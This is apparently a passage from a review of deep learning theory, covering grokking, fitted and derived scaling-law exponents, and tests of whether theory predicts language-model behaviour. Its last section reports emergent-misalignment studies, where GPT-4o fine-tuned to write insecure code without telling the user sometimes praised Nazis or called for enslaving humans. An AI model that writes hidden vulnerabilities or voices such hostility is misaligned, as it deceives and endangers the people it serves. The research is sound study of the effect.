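Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) found a first-order transition in two-layer student networks that learn from a teacher, according to a brief account in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In a first-order transition, a system jumps between two separate states, as water does when it freezes. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then it freezes at once. A network that has memorised its data resembles this supercooled water, because it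 can stay in that state for a long time although another state is more favourable.

The basin-selection paper describes the two states with the local learning coefficient (LLC), the measure of how tightly the data constrain a solution. It studies two-layer networks that add modulo p and whose K hidden units square their inputs. For a typical solution it derives an LLC of

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

With p = 97 and K = 100, this is 14,500. That is slightly below 14,550, half the number of weights, because each unit has one direction in which its weights can change without affecting the output. For example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the output unchanged. A solution that needs fewer distinct units can have a much lower LLC. If the general and memorising solutions both fit the data and the general one has a lower LLC, a Bayesian learner should prefer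 the general one.

The paper's theory does not determine when the switch happens, which depends on the optimiser. Estimates of the local learning coefficient made during training tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking, but they did not predict grokking in advance.

The free-energy formula also differs from Varma and colleagues' account on small datasets. When two solutions have equal loss, the formula favours the one with the lower LLC, however few the examples. It would therefore imply ungrokking only if the memorising solution's LLC rises with the number of examples it must store, which is a plausible but extra assumption.

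### Where the accounts disagree

The table compares what the four main theories imply about the three settings that researchers have varied most.

| Theory | Too little data | Large initial weights | No weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Network memorises, and a grokked one reverts | May slow the general circuit | Needs another force that favours efficient circuits |
| Ordered positions | Too few equations to fix the positions | No prediction | No prediction |
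| Lazy to rich | Network never learns the right features | Longer delay | Grokking still possible |
| Basin selection | Preference unchanged if both solutions fit | Timing left to the optimiser | Timing left to the optimiser |

The theories disagree most clearly about grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues called it the biggest limitation of their theory. They suggested that gradient descent already slightly favours efficient circuits and that weight decay strengthens this preference, so reducing weight decay slows grokking but does not prevent it. This explanation fits the evidence, but they added it to deal with a known problem and did not derive it. Whether networks grok without weight decay also depends on the setup. The transformers of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation, but those of Power and colleagues did.

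The explanation based on weight size has a similar difficulty. Kumar and colleagues removed grokking on MNIST by changing α without changing the initial weights. Large initial weights therefore probably matter because they make training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear.

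Ungrokking counts against the theory of ordered positions. Once a network has spaced its digits evenly, removing training examples removes equations, but the even spacing still satisfies those that remain, so nothing in the theory would move the network away from it. Varma argued similarly in the interview that there should be no reason for a network to lose the right representation once it has it.

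Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method closely related to kernel regression. This is awkward for nearly all the theories above, because linear regression has no circuits to compete and no features to learn. They also induced grokking on arithmetic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs. They suggested that it can happen in any model whose training trades off error against complexity. If they are right, either the theories above describe special cases of a more general effect, or several different effects produce the same curve.

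### When rivals predict the same result

If two theories seem equally likely and each gives a 90% chance of some result, they remain equally likely after an experiment finds that result. The result counts only against theories that made it improbable. Popper's rule from the first section has the same consequence.

Circuit efficiency, ordered positions and the lazy-to-rich theory all predict a critical dataset size, below which networks will not generalise. Power and colleagues had already seen the time to generalise rise steeply as data shrank, and confirming the shared prediction again does little to help choose between the theories. Liu and colleagues' figure of 40% for the critical size is a more useful test, because the other theories give no number for that network.

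Ungrokking distinguishes between the theories better, but it supports only part of Varma and colleagues' account. The prediction needs just two assumptions, that training drifts towards solutions with small weights and that memorising fewer examples takes smaller weights. Neither assumption requires two separate circuits. The slow phase in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* involves the same kind of drift, so with weight decay it would lead to much the same prediction. Varma and colleagues acknowledged that the theory's independent circuits are unrealistic, and that in a real network the two overlap heavily in the weights they use.

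The best-supported parts of the theories are mostly compatible. Ungrokking is evidence about which solution training ends up with, and Kumar and colleagues' experiments with α are evidence about how long training takes to get there. Circuit efficiency requires the general solution to develop slowly but does not explain why. The lazy-to-rich theory explains this slowness for networks that start with unsuitable features. Varma and colleagues doubted that large initial weights cause the slowness in arithmetic tasks, but changing α removed the delay in one of those tasks too.

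An experiment Filan proposed in the interview could still distinguish circuit efficiency from the lazy-to-rich theory. Someone would train a network that groks without weight decay until it generalises, then continue training it on smaller and smaller subsets of the data. Varma agreed that circuit efficiency predicts ungrokking below some critical size, although dataset size might not be the right quantity to vary if a different kind of efficiency is involved. Under the lazy-to-rich theory, there is no reason to expect ungrokking, because a network that has learned the right features and fits the remaining examples has almost no gradient left to change them. Varma did not report a result.

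## Predicting scaling exponents from theory and by curve-fitting

Unlike test accuracy in grokking, which jumps suddenly, the average loss of a large language model falls smoothly as training is scaled up. Engineers can therefore forecast it with fitted scaling laws, and they did so before anyone could explain why the laws held. Theorists have since offered several derivations of the exponents, but they disagree about whether the exponents come from the text, the architecture or the training method.

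### The fitted laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on varying amounts of text. The loss fell along nearly straight lines on logarithmic axes. The exponent was roughly −0.05 for compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training), −0.076 for the number of weights and −0.095 for the number of training tokens. At an exponent of −0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times more compute.

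Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted more than 400 runs with a formula that includes a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of language models with the formula L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. Training takes about 6ND floating-point operations, so a fixed compute budget has to be split between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. Hoffmann and colleagues then used similar compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla outperformed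 Gopher on most benchmarks.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with this advice to the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan's group had not matched to the length of each run. Such details of the training setup can change the fitted exponents and the advice based on them.

### Three small runs and a large one

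Suppose an engineer has trained three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and their losses are 3.60, 3.10 and 2.75. The planned model will use a million units, 10,000 times as many as the largest of the three.

If the loss is a floor plus a power law, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gap to the floor by the same factor. The two observed drops are 0.50 and 0.35, so the factor is 0.7. The next four drops should be about 0.245, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.08, which gives a forecast loss of 2.13. The implied floor is 1.93 and the exponent is 0.155.

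When extrapolating this far, a small error in the data changes the forecast a lot. If the middle loss had been 3.11 instead of 3.10, the forecast would be 2.04. The choice of formula matters even more. A power law without a floor, drawn through the last two runs, has an exponent of 0.05 and gives a forecast of 1.70, which is below the floor of the other fit. It misses the smallest run by about 0.1, but an engineer could easily decide that the smallest model was too small to include in the fit.

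### The GPT-4 forecast

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a power law with a constant term to the losses of models trained by the same method with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

This is the most impressive forecast in the subject, judged by how far it extrapolated from the data. OpenAI has said that it made the prediction in advance, though it published the forecast and the result together. It was still a curve fit, because nobody had derived the exponent. OpenAI estimated it from the small runs, as in the example above, but with better data and more care.

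Curve-fitting succeeds largely because the models are trained by the same method. The fit assumes that they are about equally well tuned, which is hard to achieve when the best learning rate changes with model size. Rules such as µP help with this tuning, so theory can contribute to an accurate forecast without explaining the curve.

### Loss since early 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reported the company's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He reported it as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* is the ordinary pretraining loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token.

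Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

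Standard scaling laws suggest that if a company multiplies its compute by the same factor every year and changes nothing else, its loss should fall more slowly each year. In the three-run example, each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by less than the one before.

But OpenAI changed a great deal else. A scaling law describes how one training recipe's results change as it is scaled up, while OpenAI's record covers a succession of recipes. Outsiders cannot check a scaling law against these data without the version of the chart Raschka wanted, with training compute on the horizontal axis. All 13 models could have matched OpenAI's internal fit exactly. But anyone who fitted a straight line to loss against calendar date for 2022–2025 and extended it through 2026 would have been badly wrong, because the recipe changed, just as the fitted power law in the first section failed once momentum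 was added.

Other evidence shows how much the recipe can matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave the same improvement as 12 times more compute, and better model recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times more. They compared the models on benchmarks because losses are not comparable between models trained on different data. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many new methods help little in small runs but much more in large ones. If so, a fit to small runs of the old design will miss the gain, and a single small trial of the new design will understate it.

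The acceleration may also have an ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare compute at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. This fits gw's account, and progress after such an unusually flat period looks steep by comparison.

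Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, because the set of held-out code is small and the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) with GPT-4o. The switch came too early to have caused the recent fall, but it could have flattened the earlier trend and inflated the ratio of seven. METR puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic has since released its own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR also sees a faster fall in that curve in 2026, though a less clear one.

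### Exponents from the geometry of the data

The oldest of the main theories treats learning as drawing a map. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, assume that real data vary in only d independent ways, however many pixels or tokens they contain. A network with N weights can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with sides proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece in each cell, its error there is proportional to the square of the side. Squaring again for the squared-error loss gives

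loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

Doubling the model's size cuts the loss by about 29% if d = 8, but by only 5% if d = 53, the dimension that would produce Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on student networks that learned from random teacher networks, where they could choose the dimension d, and it predicted the exponents well. They also tested it on image classifiers and language models, but there they had to estimate d from the activations of trained networks, so the predictions depended on those networks as well as the data.

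*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) added cases where the exponent does not depend on the data. When a model is already close to its infinite-width or infinite-data limit, the gap between its loss and the loss at that limit shrinks as 1/width or 1/data, because the gap is the first correction to the limit. Away from the limit, the paper connected the exponent to the kernel theory of learning curves. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−1−a), where i is their rank, and the target suits the kernel, the loss falls with data to the power −a. The eigenvalues can be measured before training, so the exponent can be calculated in advance, but only for networks whose features stay fixed.

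Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a model that goes beyond this limit. In their model, the loss of a lazy network falls with training time as t^(−β), where β measures how well the task suits the initial kernel. Feature learning does not change the exponent for easy tasks, where β is above 1. For harder tasks it raises the exponent to 2β/(1 + β), which is nearly double when β is small. At β = 0.2, training 100 times longer divides the lazy network's loss by 2.5 and the feature-learning network's by 4.6.

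This gives a reason for the gap between networks and kernels that Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran had measured two years earlier. Bordelon and colleagues checked the result on fully connected networks that learned artificial functions and on convolutional networks that learned images. But the calculation needs β, and nobody has a well-defined β for English text.

### Skills in order of frequency

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a language model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that a model learns the most frequently useful ones first. If the k-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1−α), the skills a model lacks after learning the first n add a loss proportional to n^(−α). A model may learn each skill suddenly, but the loss curve is smooth because it averages over thousands of them.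 The theory implies that a larger model has the same circuits as a smaller one, plus some for skills that are needed less often.

To test it on real text, they grouped tokens by the similarity of the gradients these produced in a small Pythia model, and treated each group as a skill. They had measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 for Pythia's loss, so group size should have fallen with rank as a power of about −1.08. They found a power of about −1.24, which implies a scaling exponent of 0.24, three times too large. The grouping method is too rough for this result to refute or confirm the theory. They also knew from the start which exponent they were trying to match.

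Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), cited by Biderman and colleagues, found abrupt improvements in particular skills that were visible only after sorting the examples by type, even though the overall loss curves were smooth. This gives some indirect support to the idea of discrete skills, but not to any particular exponent.

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found power-law loss curves on artificial data such as random walks on graphs, even when the data contained no explicit power law. If these curves can appear without a power law in the frequencies of skills, then finding them in language models is weak evidence for such a power law.

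### Crowded representations

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose a mechanism for power-law scaling that doesn't require a power law in the data. A model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a residual stream of width m, two random directions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. If this interference dominates the error, the loss above the floor falls as 1/m, whatever the frequencies of the concepts.

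The prediction that loss falls in inverse proportion to width comes from a small model of superposition. In published families of language models, loss fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. The match was found after those models were trained, but the theory has no parameter that could be adjusted to fit the exponent. The recent argument over whether neurons are superposed doesn't undermine the prediction, because the prediction concerns the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition.

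### An exponent from the statistics of text

Among these theories, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come closest to computing an exponent for real text. They ask how far back a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens that stand n places apart weakens as n^(−β). (This β is unrelated to Bordelon and colleagues'.) A sample of P training tokens has random noise of about 1/√P, so the model can detect correlations only up to a distance

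n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token more predictable, and the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ). Putting the two together, the loss above the floor falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and reduces the excess loss by about a third.

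| Text | β (correlations) | γ (uncertainty) | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

They trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The predicted slopes matched those of the measured loss curves over most of the range, within the statistical uncertainty. As a stricter check, they measured the loss separately for each context length. These curves look quite different, but they fell onto a single curve after rescaling by the powers of n given by the theory.

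The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its horizon, so only the horizon limits it. The data supported this for contexts of up to 12 tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks.

They describe the theory as having no free parameters, which is fair, but they measured its two inputs differently. β comes from counting pairs of tokens. To get γ, they trained a transformer on the largest dataset and fitted a power law to its loss at different context lengths. Predicting how loss depends on the amount of data therefore requires a model already trained on a lot of data. γ was nearly the same for several architectures, including one that is not a neural network, so it is plausibly a property of the text. Still, the theory would make a better advance prediction if γ came from another source, such as a compression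 program.

The tests also cover a modest range, with a usable context of a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law at short distances and another at long ones, and the prediction uses the short-distance exponent.

### Fixed fractions

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that no framework could yet robustly predict the exponents from the data and architecture alone across realistic settings. They credited Cagnetta and colleagues with progress towards one. They also remarked that the observed exponents do not look like simple fractions.

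Two months later Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed simple fractions. They combine the 1/width law with two others. The error from unfinished training falls as the cube root of training time, because of the strongly nonlinear function, softmax, that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The error from limited depth falls as 1/depth, because the layers act like independent estimators whose mistakes average out. The total is

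L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/width + c/depth + floor

where τ is the training time, weighted by the learning rate. The number of weights grows as width² × depth. If width and depth grow together, both terms therefore fall as N^(−1/3). With fresh text at every step, the amount of data grows in proportion to τ, which gives D^(−1/3). Splitting compute evenly between N and D gives an exponent of 1/6 for compute.

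They checked this against the published losses of the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer model families. With the exponents fixed and the coefficients fitted, the formula described the data well after they excluded models with too little training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a data exponent of 0.28, and a later group got 0.37 from a reconstruction of the same runs, on either side of 1/3.

All of those losses were public before the theory, so the match is post hoc. Liu and Gore also chose one of the exponents partly from data. Their toy network allows the depth error to fall as either 1/depth or 1/depth³, and they picked 1/depth because measurements on real models favoured it. They call the whole scheme a hypothesis and present it in a position paper. Their work does not overturn Simon and colleagues' judgement.

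Part of the dispute over simple fractions as exponents may come from whether the fit includes a floor. Fitting the three made-up runs above gives an exponent of 0.155 with a floor and 0.05 without one. The first is close to Liu and Gore's 1/6, and the second is the figure that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. The exponent that a theory has to match therefore depends on the curve fit, and two reasonable fits to the same runs can give exponents that differ by a factor of three.

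The two newest theories make conflicting, measurable predictions. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a different kind of text should give a different exponent, whereas in Liu and Gore's it changes only the coefficients. The two texts tested so far cannot settle the question, because the predicted exponents differ by 0.044 and the combined uncertainty is about 0.03. Settling it would require finding texts whose statistics differ much more, publishing both forecasts, and then training the models with fresh text at every step so that Liu and Gore's formula applies.

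## Whether the theories predict what language models do

An engineer can accurately forecast a language model's pretraining loss without knowing whether the trained model will use pronouns correctly or how it will answer someone who asks for medical advice. Users and regulators care most about such behaviour, and critics of deep learning theory usually ask about it first.

### Physics, biology and psychology

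In April 2026 Simon and colleagues named the theory they see emerging "learning mechanics". It would describe the training process and predict averages rather than individual answers. They describe a physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning, with psychology studying a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They place learning mechanics furthest from psychology and expect interpretability to connect the two.

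They therefore make few claims about behaviour for now. They expect a theory of large language models to take a long time, and in the meantime they put their hopes in theories of single components, such as rules for learning rates or kernel-based methods for tracing an output back to the training examples behind it. They compare these theories with electromagnetism, which gave other sciences optical and radiological instruments without explaining everything those sciences study.

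They also expect the mature theory to work for realistic models and to break down in many small or handcrafted ones. So far, however, the closest matches between theory and experiment have mostly come from small networks trained on simple data.

### Explaining what experimenters had already found

In *Quick Paper Review*, a LessWrong post, a reviewer who liked the paper by Simon and colleagues thought it made a good case that there will be some theory of deep learning, but a weaker case that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer wrote that most work in learning mechanics has gone into re-deriving known effects. That is largely true of the programmes described so far, since experimenters found double descent, the edge of stability and grokking before anyone explained them. The reviewer made an exception for µP, the rules for scaling learning rates with network width, but added that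 engineers could have found them by experiment or from a toy model.

The reviewer also thought the programme's goals were too modest. They do not include working out which algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use the programme to audit a model.

Some of this pessimism goes back to 2016. Theorists then mostly tried to prove that a network's error on new data could not be much larger than its error on the training data. A standard proof counts the functions that training could produce. If there are M of them and n training examples, the gap between the two errors is very probably no more than about

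√(ln M / 2n)

A method that can produce only a few functions must therefore generalise. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained ordinary networks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly. On ImageNet, a standard classifier fitted 95.2% of random labels. If a network can fit any labelling of 50,000 images into ten classes, the number of functions it can produce, M, is at least 10^50,000, and the formula limits the gap between training and test error to 107%. This bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The same networks generalise well when the labels are real, so an explanation has to involve the data.

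The reviewer regarded this result as more or less the end of the older kind of theory, but within days of the review, after rereading the newer literature, conceded that this was too harsh. µP had grown out of studies of signals in deep networks by Schoenholz and others, although it had seemed to be one brilliant person's work. At least one tradition had therefore accumulated results over the years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still thought that a theory of why networks generalise, and of which features they learn, was far from established.

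### Whether the missing theory is about data

A commenter under the review argued instead that the complexity probably lies in the data, since sophisticated mathematics has had so much trouble connecting to the best language models. In physics, nearly any large collection of molecules behaves like a gas, but the strength of a piece of metal can depend on the details of that particular piece. Deep learning theory has mostly succeeded with behavior that, like a gas's, doesn't depend on such details. Predicting what fine-tuning will do requires knowing which tasks resemble each other. Writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody can yet calculate this from the tasks alone.

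The reviewer answered that the learning procedure must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theories of learning had been. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both kinds of theory. Neither side offered a test, but if the data largely determine behaviour, some measurable property of the training text should predict what a model will do.

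### A grammar rule that a model learned and lost

*Natural Ungrokking* looks for such a property. It trains a transformer with 11.5 million weights on either the children's stories of TinyStories or ordinary web pages, then tests whether the model continues "Sue cried because" with "she" or "he". "He" is more common on the web, so a model trained on web pages has to use the name to override its default. As a control, the paper uses "Tom cried because", where the name and the default agree.

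In one run on web text, the model chose correctly on 94% of the held-out test sentences by step 925. Between steps 3,500 and 4,400 it scored close to zero on them but stayed at 100% on the control sentences, so it could still handle the construction but had gone back to "he". This happened without any training text being removed, whereas in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments the network continued training on a reduced dataset. The change was not visible in the loss curve.

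The researchers explain the collapse as a competition between the rule and the default. They tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" after a girl's name. In the two web runs where this measure passed its validity check, the difference crossed zero within 100 steps of the collapse.

Their main claim is that whether a rule survives depends on how often the text demonstrates it. In TinyStories, "she" follows a female cue about 1.7 times per thousand tokens, but in web text this was too rare for their counter to measure. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories and in none of the nine on web text. The amount of text per weight never changed whether a rule survived, only how far it fell if it didn't.

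Two collections of text differ in many other ways, so the researchers also edited TinyStories directly. When they changed every "she" after a girl's name to "he", the rule disappeared in all three runs. They also edited the choice between "a" and "an", at five strengths, and left the rest of the text unchanged.

| Share of "an" changed to "a" | Examples for the rule per example against | Final accuracy |
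|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.92 | 67% |
| 67% | 0.47 | 49% |
| 75% | 0.32 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 13% |
| All | 0 | 0% |

These edits turn evidence for the rule into evidence against it, so it is not very surprising that the model stopped following the rule. The reverse experiment is more interesting because it failed. The researchers added sentences about girls and boys with the right pronouns to the web text, at up to three times the density found in TinyStories, and the rule did not recover in any run. At the same density as TinyStories, the added names appeared with 3,565 correct pronouns for every wrong one, compared with about 8 in TinyStories. Adding all the sentences before the rule usually collapses did not help either. One run reached 100% while the extra sentences lasted, then lost the rule again.

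The pattern also appeared in models that other laboratories had trained. In the Pythia family, every model from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights learned the pronoun rule early, but those with fewer than 410 million weights then lost it. Performance fell further in smaller models, as the researchers had predicted.

### The scoreboard and the missing threshold

They wrote down each prediction, and the conditions under which a test would not count, before reading the data that would test it. The table groups the predictions by subject.

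| What the predictions concerned | Passed | Failed | Could not be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rules survive in which text | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Models trained by other laboratories | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Where the survival threshold lies | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The internal margin between rule and default | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroying a rule | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Restoring a rule | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| New test sentences | 3 | 0 | 0 |

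The total of 22 passes makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is. For example, two of the four passes on restoring a rule came from predictions that a weak or late dose would have no effect.

The failed predictions about the threshold matter most. The researchers had registered a simple theory that a rule survives when the evidence for it outweighs the evidence for the competing default. Rules with a higher ratio of supporting to competing evidence should have done better on web text, and the two gender rules that collapse there should have had the lowest ratios. The ranking was roughly right in one of the three web conditions (a correlation of 0.8) but reversed in the other two (−0.5), with only three or four rules in each. The rule for "a" and "an" survived although its ratio was 2.5, lower than the 6.9 for the gender rules.

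The counting program caused part of the trouble, because it missed girls' names that the web tokenizer splits into several pieces. A cruder count gives the two gender rules ratios of 0.46 and 0.50, the only ones below 1, as the theory requires. But the researchers found this afterwards, so they have trained 18 more runs, which they have not looked at, to test the revised version properly.

They found a regularity that can forecast the direction of a change in behaviour, and they registered the forecast publicly. Edits to the text confirm that the regularity is causal, at least when the edits destroy a rule. But the one part of the forecast that gave a number failed, and neither they nor any of the programmes in the earlier sections derived the regularity from the equations of training. The theory that comes closest says that models learn skills in order of frequency. It fits the finding that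 larger models keep the rule, but it does not explain how a model can lose a skill while still training on text that supports it.

### Forecasting a transformer's outputs from two strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, came much closer to a derivation using simpler data. They trained transformers on a fixed collection of tasks and predicted the networks' answers without looking at the weights. In one version, each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. The prompt lists some draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next draw.

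There are two sensible ways to predict the next colour. A memorising strategy works out which of the training urns the draws probably came from. A generalising strategy ignores the training urns and counts colours, so unlike the memorising strategy it works on urns the network has never seen. Suppose the training set has two urns, one 90% red and one 20% red, and the prompt shows three reds and one blue. The memorising strategy gives the first urn a probability of 0.92 and red a probability of 0.84. The generalising strategy, which assumes at first that every mix is equally likely, gives red a probability of 0.67.

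Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's answer as a weighted average of the two. The log odds in favour of memorising are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than generalising does. ΔK is how much more complex memorising is, with each strategy's complexity first raised to a power β. Complexity is estimated by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The memorising strategy must store every urn, so its complexity grows with the number of urns. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the evidence for memorising accumulates and can outweigh the complexity term, which explains why networks sometimes learn to generalise and later stop.

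They fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of networks from 11 training runs under some of the conditions, then used the formula to calculate the outputs under the rest. On linear regression tasks, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs, and it did about as well on the other two kinds of task.

The formula also implied something new. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

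N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity gap makes the time until the switch between strategies four times as long. The switch should therefore come more than proportionally later as the number of urns rises, and it may never come if the two strategies give nearly the same answers. The measured times followed the predicted curve except at the last two points. Wurgaft and colleagues lowered the learning rate during this experiment because doing so kept the networks closer to the theory, so the test was not neutral.

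This is an unusually precise prediction of behaviour, but it needs three numbers from the networks it describes, and it assumes that the theorist can list the possible strategies beforehand. Wurgaft and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend the method to a task with four known strategies, but there is no such list for ordinary text.

### Preregistered tests inside and outside a theory's assumptions

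Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied the popular idea that large models converge on the same internal representation of the world, whatever their design or training data. Their work shows what can happen when a theory is applied outside the setting in which it was proved. Simon and colleagues count the growing similarity between models as a reason to expect a general theory.

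Shi and colleagues argue that other researchers disagreed about whether the convergence is real because their tests differed in strictness. Suppose one model places three pairs of images at distances 1, 2 and 3, and another places them at 1, 4 and 9. The models would pass a test that compares the order of the distances but fail one that compares the distances themselves. The method of analysis can also change the result. In one comparison involving the LLaMA-1 language models, the similarity measure rose with model size (a trend of 0.68), but after a standard correction for chance it fell with size (−0.85).

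They then proved two theorems about which kinds of agreement to expect between models trained separately. One concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The encoder can stretch the compressed version in any direction as long as the decoder undoes the stretching, so whether two runs produce the same distances between compressed inputs depends on the training procedure. The other theorem shows that models trained with two different objectives agree on the order of the distances but not on their sizes.

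Shi and colleagues preregistered tests of both theorems. The main predictions held in the two simple models, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions. These failures don't refute the theorems, which don't cover those networks, but they are informative because results from the simple models alone would have made the predictions look almost entirely correct. The predictions were about internal structure, though, and a theory could get that right without predicting anything a model writes.

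### Bad code and general malice

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported a well-known surprise in recent language-model behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. When they asked it unrelated questions, it sometimes praised Nazis or called for humans to be enslaved. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers like these about 20% of the time. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

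Researchers discovered by chance that training a language model on bad code made it praise Hitler and express hostility to humans, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising each of a long list of possible results would be. The respondents rated the real results highly surprising, especially these two. The ratings reflect expert intuition, so they do not refute any particular theory, but no theory of learning had led these experts to expect such results.

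The effect turned out to be easy to produce. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that a group at Imperial College London got it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and that it appeared more often than after fine-tuning on insecure code.

By August 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) had claimed that emergent misalignment could be predicted from the original model. The paper took 822 prompts from real chatbot users that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's activations on each prompt lay from its average activations on the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for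 the same models before fine-tuning.

The result fits the kernel equation from the second section, in which a correction on one example shifts the output most on inputs the network treats similarly. Li and colleagues did not test the equation, because they measured similarity in activations instead of gradients. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

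The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well a single answer can be forecast. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also reported only the best-performing layer of each model, but many other layers gave similar results, so this choice probably mattered less than the averaging. The distance predicts where malice will appear, but doesn't explain why bad advice produces it.

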